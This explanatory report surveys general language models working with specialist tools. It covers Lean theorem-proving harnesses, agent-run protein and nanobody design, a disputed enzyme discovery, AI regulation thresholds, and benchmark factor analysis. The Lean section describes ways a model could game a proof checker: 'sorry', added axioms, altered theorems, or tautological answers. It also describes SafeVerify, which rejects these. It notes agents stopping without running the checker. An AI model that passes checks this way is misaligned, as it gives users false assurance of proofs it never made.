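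The Erdős row leaves out a sixth problem, Erdős 125, because h1 never solved it and cost per success is undefined when there are no successes. All 16 of h1's attempts ended with Lean running out of time, while full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in half of its attempts. Across all six problems, full AlphaProof Nexus has an average success rate of about 72%, compared with 69% for h1. h1 is still much cheaper on the other five problems, but it has the higher success rate only if Erdős 125 is left out.

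The simple loop also solved an especially hard problem for which another team had designed a separate workflow. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports solving all 12 Putnam problems, with problem A5 taking 2,040 minutes. For A5, its developers switched to a coordinator with several subagents and set a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 alone in h1 solved A5 for about $82. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a limit and the second is an amount spent.

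### The bitter lesson

Moalla and colleagues present these results as an example of the "bitter lesson" that computing power tends to beat human knowledge of a field. The name comes from a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The lesson is bitter for the people who supplied the knowledge because it often helps at first.

In theorem proving, the human knowledge built into a system is a plan to write an outline, split it into lemmas, and assign each lemma to a prover. The alternative is to let a general model decide how to work and give it more time. Newer models improved h1 without any change to its loop. On FormalQualBench, it solved 9 theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, 13 with Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Opus 4.7, MerLean's planned workflow solved one more theorem than h1, but h1 passed that score with Opus 4.8. MerLean would probably improve with a better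 model too, but nobody has reported that test.

This conclusion is in tension with Kung and colleagues' account of LEAP. They credit much of its success to planned decomposition and the shared graph of lemmas. When they removed the sharing, the Basic score fell from 83.3% to 73.3% and the Advanced score from 56.7% to 40.0%. When they removed the language model that reviews proposed lemmas, LEAP failed to solve Putnam problem A5 in eight runs, although the full system had solved it within two. In one failed run, LEAP unfolded a definition, folded it back, and proposed the original theorem as a lemma in its own proof.

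Both findings could be true. The ablations show that these parts help LEAP, but they don't show that a system needs LEAP's plan to perform well. On Putnam 2025, h1 solved all 12 problems with the same Gemini model in single runs that took 608 minutes in total, compared with 822 for LEAP. Kung and colleagues' simple loop allowed only 20 revisions, far fewer than h1 can make, so part of the gap between that loop and LEAP may come from extra computing rather than planning. Running h1 on Lean-IMO-Bench with the same model and budget as LEAP would test this, but Moalla and colleagues did not include that benchmark.

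Even a simple loop's performance depends heavily on how the model interacts with Lean. AxProverBase, another simple loop, makes the model write out the whole proof again after each round of feedback. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Over 40% of AxProverBase's failed checks stopped because the proof tried to import a nonexistent part of the library. This error cannot happen in h1 because the file already imports the whole library.

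Other comparisons isolate smaller parts of the interface:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give h1 its search and testing tools (100 Putnam problems) | 49 | 69 |
| Add summaries between rounds (672 PutnamBench problems) | 554 | 598 |
| Replace the standard tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with h1's prompt and Lean tools (100 algebra problems) | 63 | 73 |
| Move the same Claude model from that setup into h1 (same problems) | 73 | 83 |

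Claude Code sometimes stopped without calling the checker or after a failed attempt. In h1, the loop controls when the run stops, and a failed check always starts another round.

Moalla and colleagues argue that people should work on the interface and leave the proof strategy to the model, but their own detailed prompt includes some proof strategy. It tells the model to break a complex proof into lemmas, sketch its structure with unproved parts, and then prove the pieces. This is essentially the strategy that LEAP enforces, though here it is only advice. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts also tell the model not to give up, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that instruction from that of the advice about lemmas.

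The bitter lesson doesn't by itself favour general models over specialised ones. AlphaProof also relied on computation instead of human proof strategies, and its training loop is close to what Sutton recommends. Developers train general models on problems that programs can check, though they don't disclose the details, so these models may owe some of their skill in Lean to similar training. The 2026 results show that a model people can use for many other tasks can now also prove theorems, but not that it learned to do so from ordinary text.

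### The model and the checker

The later experiments also help show what Marcus's argument gets right. Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi worked on AlphaProof Nexus, says the strongest systems for both formal and informal mathematics are typically harnesses around general models. The formal ones are still hybrids, because they contain Lean. Without the loop with Lean, Gemini solved none of the 12 Putnam problems, so the checker and the procedure around it were clearly important.

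But changing only the language model made just as large a difference. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and none with the smaller models, although Lean was the same each time. A hybrid's success is therefore not evidence that its language model contributes little. Between 2024 and 2026, general models replaced the specialised prover, while the symbolic checker stayed.

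Marcus's complaint about translation also applies less than it did. Models that write in ordinary language can work from the original question, and Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate the OEIS conjectures into Lean. People still had to check the 44 successes for translation errors.

### What Lean guarantees

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from Lean's basic axioms and the definitions in the file and its libraries. A reader can skip thousands of lines of argument and still know the conclusion is correct, provided Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, is sound.

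A Lean file can compile without an error and still not prove the original theorem. The command "sorry" closes a goal without proving it, and a model could also add a convenient axiom or change the theorem into an easier one. Moalla and colleagues therefore use SafeVerify, which compares the submitted theorem with the original, rejects "sorry" and unapproved axioms, and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel. It also rejects proofs that rely on the result of a compiled program. Excluding these reduced AxProverBase's accepted proofs by 35 across nine runs.

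None of these checks can tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of research problems in Lean. It settled eight that the collection listed as open, including variants of two Erdős problems. For two of the eight, the researchers first had to correct the statement. The work also exposed statements that were wrong in various ways:

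| Problem | What was wrong with the Lean statement |
|---|---|
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | It left out the assumption that any two points have separate neighbourhoods, so it also covered strange spaces that the conjecture is not about |
| Erdős 507, on the areas of triangles | It allowed negative areas and triangles that use the same point twice |
| Green 16, on an extremal quantity | It asked for one number as the answer for every N, although the answer depends on N |
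| Erdős 566 and 567, on Ramsey numbers of graphs | It counted the edges of a graph where the original question counts vertices |

h1 found a short, valid disproof of the written statement of the Poincaré conjecture. The disproof revealed that the statement was missing an assumption, but it did not resolve the conjecture itself, one of the best-known open problems in topology.

Problems that ask for a value create another difficulty. If a problem asks for the largest possible size of some set, and the Lean file has a blank for the answer, a model could fill the blank with "the largest possible size of the set". The model then only has to prove that a quantity equals itself, which is easy. Moalla and colleagues did not count such results, and either fixed the answer in advance or excluded the problem.

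Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős 125 is about the density of a set of numbers, and mathematicians can define density in several ways. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for one definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues then restated the problem using the definition they thought was intended, and the agent solved that version too. It also solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green in which certain functions were real-valued, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent could not settle the intended version at first, and did so only after a numerical search suggested a counterexample.

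Automatic tests can catch some of these errors. Before attempting an OEIS conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the correct first few terms. This helps detect a wrong definition, but the Lean statement of the conjecture could still be wrong.

Misstated problems are likely to be overrepresented among an agent's successes, because a mistake often makes a problem much easier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and an agent can settle half of the wrong ones but only 2.5% of the correct ones, roughly the share of Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved. The agent would settle about 24 correct statements and 25 wrong ones, so about half of its apparent discoveries would answer the wrong question, even though every proof was valid. Someone who understands the original problem therefore has to read the formal statement after each success,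 as Tsoukalas and colleagues' experts did. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof.

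## Language-model agents that use specialist tools

Lean is one of many specialised programs that a general model can run. Others predict protein structures, design new proteins or search DNA databases. A model can call these programs to complete tasks it cannot do alone.

Developers call a language model an agent when its harness lets it act, examine the result and choose what to do next. Suppose a biologist asks an agent for the structure of a protein. The model writes a command containing the protein's sequence, and the harness runs a folding program and returns its output as text. The model can then explain the prediction or run another command. Liu and colleagues point out that the model's reasoning can affect the prediction only through the inputs the folding program accepts.

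The inputs an agent gives a specialist tool can make a large difference to the results. OpenDDE, a specialised structure predictor, had a mean TM-score of 0.938 on FoldBench-334 when Liu and colleagues gave it an alignment of related sequences, but only 0.438 when they gave it each sequence alone. An agent that builds the alignment first would get far better results from OpenDDE than one that doesn't, even if neither agent could predict a protein's structure itself.

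### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

In July 2025, researchers at Stanford University and CZ Biohub San Francisco, a nonprofit research centre, described the Virtual Lab in *Nature*. Its agents are language models with different roles, and they hold meetings by exchanging text. The researchers used it to design small proteins that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) explains that a person gives the problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which creates the other agents it needs. For this project, it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Another agent acts as a critic.

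The agents chose to work on nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, rather than whole antibodies because they reasoned that computer models are more reliable for smaller molecules. They also chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, note that this agrees with earlier work led by people, so the agents may have drawn the idea from published research.

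Specialised programs then evaluated the possible changes:

1. ESM, a protein language model, estimated how plausible each mutation was, given the patterns in natural proteins.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins, predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the viral protein.
3. Rosetta, which models physical energies, refined the structures and estimated how strongly they would bind.

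The agents planned the procedure, but the three programs made the predictions. The agents then combined these predictions into a weighted score and selected 92 designs.

People produced the nanobodies in bacteria and tested them. More than 90% of the designs were soluble, which suggests that the mutations had not ruined the original structures. Two designs gained the ability to bind to recent variants. One bound to JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original strain. The other bound to JN.1, which its parent nanobody could not do. Kim and colleagues caution that binding alone does not show that a nanobody stops infection or is safe.

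Two of the selected designs, about 2%, bound to the new variants. The three programs worked like an unreliable verifier, because most of the designs that scored well did not bind, and only laboratory tests could identify the two that did.

CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* reports that people contributed about 1% of the words in the meetings. Word count is a poor measure of their share of the work, because choosing the problem and setting the budget take few words, and the laboratory experiments aren't counted. People also installed the specialist programs, some at the agents' request.

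Kim and colleagues report that agents with specialist roles and a critic produced more coherent plans than generic agents, which tended to repeat themselves. That comparison tests the harness, but it doesn't show how much the agents added to the specialist programs. To find out, the laboratory would need to test nanobodies chosen by a simple fixed procedure that runs the same programs.

### Claude runs the design programs

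Anthropic later tried a similar arrangement on a larger scale. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, then ran publicly available programs that propose protein shapes, find sequences for them and predict whether the result will bind. Two outside companies made and tested the designs.

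Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10% to 15%, based on a public collection of designs.

| Model and setup | Limit on computing | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 12,500 processor-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 12,500 processor-hours in total | 26.7% |
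| Mythos Preview, each target separately | 2,500 processor-hours per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic ran the separate sessions to find out whether concentrating on one target would help, but these sessions also had a larger computing allowance per target. In the combined sessions, fourteen targets shared 12,500 hours, or fewer than 900 each, and the separate sessions could use almost three times as much. Extra computing may therefore explain part of the improvement. The set of targets was also slightly different.

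The first two rows compare two general models with the same tools. Mythos Preview did slightly better overall, but only Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. Anthropic doesn't know why. None of the 90 attempts across the three setups produced a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface is hard to grip.

After the sessions began, people only approved requests, kept the computers running and ordered the laboratory tests. But they had already chosen the targets and written a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins. For a comparison with human experts, the experts would need the same programs and computing power as Claude. In a public competition for one target, RBX1, 3.7% of entries bound to it. In the separate Claude sessions, 40% of designs did, but the competition's entrants probably varied widely in skill and resources.

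### Measuring what a tool adds

Two differences help to separate the contributions. Let ψ(m, t) be the expected score when model m uses tool t, and let s be a simple script that runs the same tool in a fixed way:

gain from the tool = ψ(m, t) − ψ(m, no tool)

gain from the model = ψ(m, t) − ψ(s, t)

Protein folding is an extreme case, in which the tool could provide all of the gain. On the sample of proteins from FoldBench-334, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.213 when it wrote coordinates itself, while ESMFold scored 0.841. An agent built on Opus could gain 0.628 just by passing on ESMFold's predictions, which a script of a few lines could do equally well. The model could contribute much more to designing binders, where someone has to choose and combine several programs. Anthropic's three setups all used Claude with the specialist programs, so their results don't show how much either contributed.

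Mathematics has better paired comparisons. Using the same model, h1 solved many more Putnam problems with search and proof-testing tools than without them. Gemini, however, solved the same nine Erdős problems with or without AlphaProof and evolutionary search. A tool adds less when the general model can already do most of what the tool does.

The protein studies discussed here include no such pair. Liu and colleagues tested commercial chat models on folding without tools, and Anthropic tested Claude on design with them. Because the tasks and models differed, the gap between the results cannot show how much the tools helped. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics*, Karim, Alvi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies and concluded that specialised models outperformed general ones. They recommend using language models to reason and checkable tools to ground the answers. That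 is sensible, but comparing specialised models with general ones cannot show how well a general model uses a specialised one.

Researchers who test a model "without tools" also have to specify whether it may write programs. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw files from a chemistry laboratory but no software for reading them. One file's format was undocumented, so Claude worked out how it stored the data, wrote code to read it, and checked the results against the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664 scans. Claude calculated that the sample was 96.4% pure, while the laboratory's own analysis gave 96.33%. The experiment covered only one routine sample, but it shows that a general model can sometimes write a specialist tool that it hasn't been given.

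### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The work concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many laboratory uses.

Anthropic's scientists chose this family of enzymes and asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 relevant genes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA segments in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats lay beside genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The pattern attracted attention because CRISPR also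 contains regular repeats.

Specialist programs may have contributed less here than in the Virtual Lab. The agents wrote their own search software, which narrowed the databases to promising candidates. But in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report, based on session records, that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They link this to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. Yoon and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

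The laboratory results are modest so far. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the researchers put the repeated DNA into bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the RNA does. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company's claimed discovery is the connection between the enzyme, the repeats and the second protein.

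Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, he says that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years and found the repeats more than a year earlier. They had not published the work but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for writing and coding. A bioengineer at another institution confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems.

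Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre told CNN he cannot show that the company took his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand and directed the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They gave the agents five example enzymes, according to the Irish Times, and did not publish the exact prompts with their results.

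The dispute is about both who found the system first and how Claude found it. Mestre's records could show that his group was first without showing that Claude relied on them. The DNA was public, so two searches could have found the same pattern independently. Mestre doubts that the agents could have done so this quickly, because the systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence. Claude could also have drawn on a public patent filing from 2023, made by a company Mestre had advised. The filing covered the enzymes, but it is unclear whether it mentioned the repeats.

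To test some of these explanations, Anthropic could ask the model about this enzyme family without supplying any DNA. If the model described the repeats, it had probably learned about them in training; if not, that explanation would be less likely but still possible. Anthropic could also repeat the search with different example enzymes to see how much the choice of examples had guided it. If it published the full prompts, outside biologists could judge how much expert knowledge the prompts contained.

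Outside scientists differ on how to divide the credit between the agents and the people. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that an agent judging what was interesting in the data is a real change from one following instructions to analyse it. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin emphasised the experts who directed the work, since four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The two views are compatible, because people chose a productive place to look and an agent picked out the anomaly. But it is hard to tell how good the agents' judgement is without knowing how often they flag patterns that lead nowhere.

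### How rules separate general and narrow models

Lawmakers also have to define the boundaries between kinds of AI system. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises the definition as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into various other systems.

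The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a more practical test. A model generally qualifies as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video (SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025). A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may also count as a systemic risk, which brings further duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

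AlphaFold would fall outside this definition however much computing its training used, because it produces coordinates for one kind of problem. A chess engine would also fall outside it. Producing text isn't enough to meet the definition, since a program that only transcribes speech produces text but doesn't perform a wide range of tasks.

The United States briefly took a different approach. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes interim thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* page now lists the order as defunct.

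A threshold a thousand times lower makes sense if a specialised model can gain important abilities with much less training than a general one. It also shows that narrow models can be harmful. The EU's definition exempts narrow models from the duties for general-purpose ones, while the US order singled out one kind of narrow model for closer attention.

### Where tool use strains the separation

Both sets of rules measure the computation used to train a single model, but an agent's abilities may come from several models. Suppose a general model below the US threshold used a biological model below the separate threshold for such models. Neither would have triggered the reporting rule, even if together they could do something that neither could do alone. Adding their training computation together wouldn't solve this, because the total is a poor guide to how well one model can use the other.

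Further training can blur the categories as well. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Calpha's main training stage updated about 9 billion weights on 2 billion tokens, so it took roughly

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about a thousandth of the US threshold for biological models. That threshold probably would not have applied anyway, because the underlying model was trained mainly on other data.

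A specialised program can also become more useful without more training. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average. An agent with a fixed computing budget could then run about four times as many predictions. Products such as Claude Science make it routine to combine language models with specialist tools. R&D World reports that Claude Science connects Anthropic's existing models to more than 60 scientific databases and other resources.

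There is still a good case for separating specialised systems from general-purpose ones. A protein-folding program takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output, so researchers can measure its accuracy, and the measurement remains useful when an agent runs the program on similar proteins with suitable inputs. The general model makes mistakes that testing the folding program would not reveal, such as choosing the wrong program, leaving out an alignment or misreporting a result. If regulators treated every program an agent can call as general-purpose, the label would cover chess engines and calculators, whose makers cannot foresee everything an agent might use them for. Calling the general model a protein folder would be just as misleading, because the model would lose most of that ability without the program.

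Regulators could keep both categories and also require tests of the combined system, with the tools and permissions that users will have. Companies already set some limits at this level. In August 2026, Anthropic was withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon, and it planned to give scientists access through a separate programme.

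## Why one test score predicts another among language models

Nobody can test a general model on every task, so people infer much of what it can do from its scores on some benchmarks. This often works because language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. All the evidence for this pattern comes from language models, so it does not support predictions about other kinds of system.

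### Five models, three tests and a chess engine

The table gives invented scores, in percent, for five language models and a chess engine.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Model C | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Model D | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Model E | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Chess engine | – | – | 98 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. If x and y are a model's distances from the average on two tests, the correlation is

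r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

The five models average 50 on each test. If x and y are a model's deviations from that average in mathematics and coding, then Σxy is 1,650, Σx² is 2,000 and Σy² is 1,550, so the correlation r is 0.94. The correlation is also 0.94 between mathematics and chess, and it is 0.82 between coding and chess.

Factor analysis summarises such correlations by assuming that the tests share an unobserved quantity, g. Once every test has the same average and spread, the score of model m on test t is

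score = λ_t · g_m + e

Here g_m is the model's level of the common factor, and the loading λ_t is how strongly the test depends on it. The remainder e covers everything specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, captures about 93% of the variation for the five models, compared with a third if the tests were uncorrelated.

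Straight lines fitted to the five models' scores predict that a system scoring 98 on chess will score 83 in mathematics and 75 in coding. Both predictions are useless for the chess engine, which cannot read the questions. Counting its missing scores as zeros would lower the correlation between mathematics and chess from 0.94 to 0.12, and the one between coding and chess from 0.82 to 0. A correlation depends on which systems are included, so adding a single very different system can eliminate it.

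The same mistake is possible with a language model that uses tools. If model A could call the chess engine, its chess score might rise from 10 to 98. The line would then predict a mathematics score of 83, but model A would still score 20.

### What researchers have measured

Psychologists found this pattern in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in those scores.

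*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from HELM, a public collection of tests for language models. The average correlation between scores on different tests was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text), and concluded that these models do not have one uniform ability. Their sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method found similar factors.

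Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near copies, which left 591. The average correlation between test scores was 0.73, higher than in people. However, nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge were almost perfectly correlated. Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the pattern to make forecasts. A scaling law relates a model's performance to its size, data or training computation. Researchers normally have to train a series of models to find one, but Ruan and colleagues used 77 existing models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer has trained in a similar way. The team reduced eight benchmarks to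 a few components and found that, within a family f, each component S roughly followed

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

where C is the training computation and θ_f and ν_f are constants for that family. Some families therefore gain more from the same computation than others. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform on tests of agents.

Later studies also found a strong common factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one, along with weaker links between particular tests, such as two that both include mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) each attribute most of the variation to a single dimension.

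| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

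These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different methods and tests. The study with the highest figure for a single factor or component used the fewest models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions, although as few as five models may have taken both.

Epoch AI provides better evidence that the common factor is broad. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics score therefore typically predicts a coding score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score.

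### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts language models on a single scale, even if they have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

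A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The study estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score about 12% and GPT-5 about 90%.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That rule would exclude the chess engine in the invented table.

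Ho and colleagues checked their capability values against time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The capability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, but they used one to find out how well the simplest approach would work.

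### Why the scores rise together

Most language models have much the same network design, learn to predict similar text, and then go through similar further training. Text from the internet includes mathematical arguments, computer code and historical facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it tends to improve at many tasks together. More computation and data therefore raise many scores at once.

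The tests also share features, so a model that misunderstands instructions or answers in the wrong format can lose marks on all of them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that theories of human testing treat errors as random, whereas a language model's errors can depend systematically on the wording of a question or the settings of a run. If testers use the same style of prompt throughout, a model that handles it badly may score poorly on several tests.

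A common factor does not prove that learning one subject helps with another. A developer with a large budget can buy better training data for mathematics, coding and medicine separately. Its models would then do well in all three subjects even if learning one did not help with the others.

A chess engine shares none of these causes with language models. It does not learn from text or follow written instructions, and more training only makes it better at chess. AlphaFold uses attention layers, as language models do, but its data and output are different. Chess engines may well have their own common factor, since an engine that is good at endgames is probably good at openings. But that factor would describe differences between chess engines, and an engine's score on it could not be compared with a language model's score on the factor for language models.

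Burden cites researchers who make a similar distinction in animals, proposing one general factor for differences within a species and another for differences between species. Other researchers think there is only weak evidence for the within-species factor in animals other than humans. Even if people's scores on two tests were strongly correlated, that would not justify using a dog's score on one to predict its score on the other.

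### Size, release date or ability

The common factor may mainly reflect differences in model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult benchmark. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of weights could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the pattern, but a moderate correlation remains.

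Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor a proxy for scale. In a standard analysis, this factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's preferred analysis included model size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with a curve. In that analysis, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up because of the curve rather than model size.

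Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that test scores contain information that size does not. Kearns predicted models' results on each of 19 sets of questions, once from the models' size and once from their scores on the other 18 sets. The average squared error was 3.56 using size and 1.47 using a standard summary of the other scores. The other scores gave better predictions for every set. Ilić and Gignac also found only a moderate correlation, 0.54, between their general factor and the number of weights.

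Release date is harder to rule out as an explanation. Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover models from a wide range of years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two from 2026 score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. The correlation across all four is 0.95, yet within each year the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. Someone who used the overall correlation to choose between two new models would be misled.

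Newer models also tend to have better training data and methods, which are not reflected in their number of weights. This could explain some of the correlation that remained after Kearns accounted for size. Comparing models with similar release dates, sizes and training computation would be a better test, though it would leave far fewer models to study.

Size and ability can both be part of the explanation. Larger models may do better on many tests because size improves one ability that all the tests require, or because it improves several separate abilities. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters when a developer changes only one part of the training, for example by giving a small model a lot of extra mathematics. The model's other scores would also rise if the tests all relied on one ability, but might not if they relied on separate ones.

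### Where the pattern breaks down among language models

Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second component associated with strength at agent tasks but weakness at vision and mathematics. Its statistical significance was borderline.

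Training can also raise one ability while lowering another. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX had the best language modelling scores but were mediocre at reasoning.

Benchmark scores can be too high if test questions leak into the training data. Kearns cites evidence that models memorise such questions, and that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can considerably affect their results. A leak from one benchmark makes that score a poor guide to the others. If a developer trains a model to do well on many benchmarks, all its scores rise together, and the increase appears as general ability in a factor analysis. Kearns also cites a study that found that companies distorted comparisons on a popular leaderboard by choosing which results to report.

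Some abilities appear in only a few models. Recent Claude models could continue protein sequences much better than the other companies' models that researchers tested, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better chess than most models of its time. A common factor could not have predicted either ability, because it reflects only the tests used to calculate it.

### Ability scales that do not depend on other models

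*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) objects that common factors depend heavily on which models and tests researchers choose. Its alternative, ADeLe, which *Nature* published in 2026, rates the questions before using any model's answers. It uses 18 scales: 11 for abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A rating of 0 means a question does not require the ability, and the highest rating is "5 or above".

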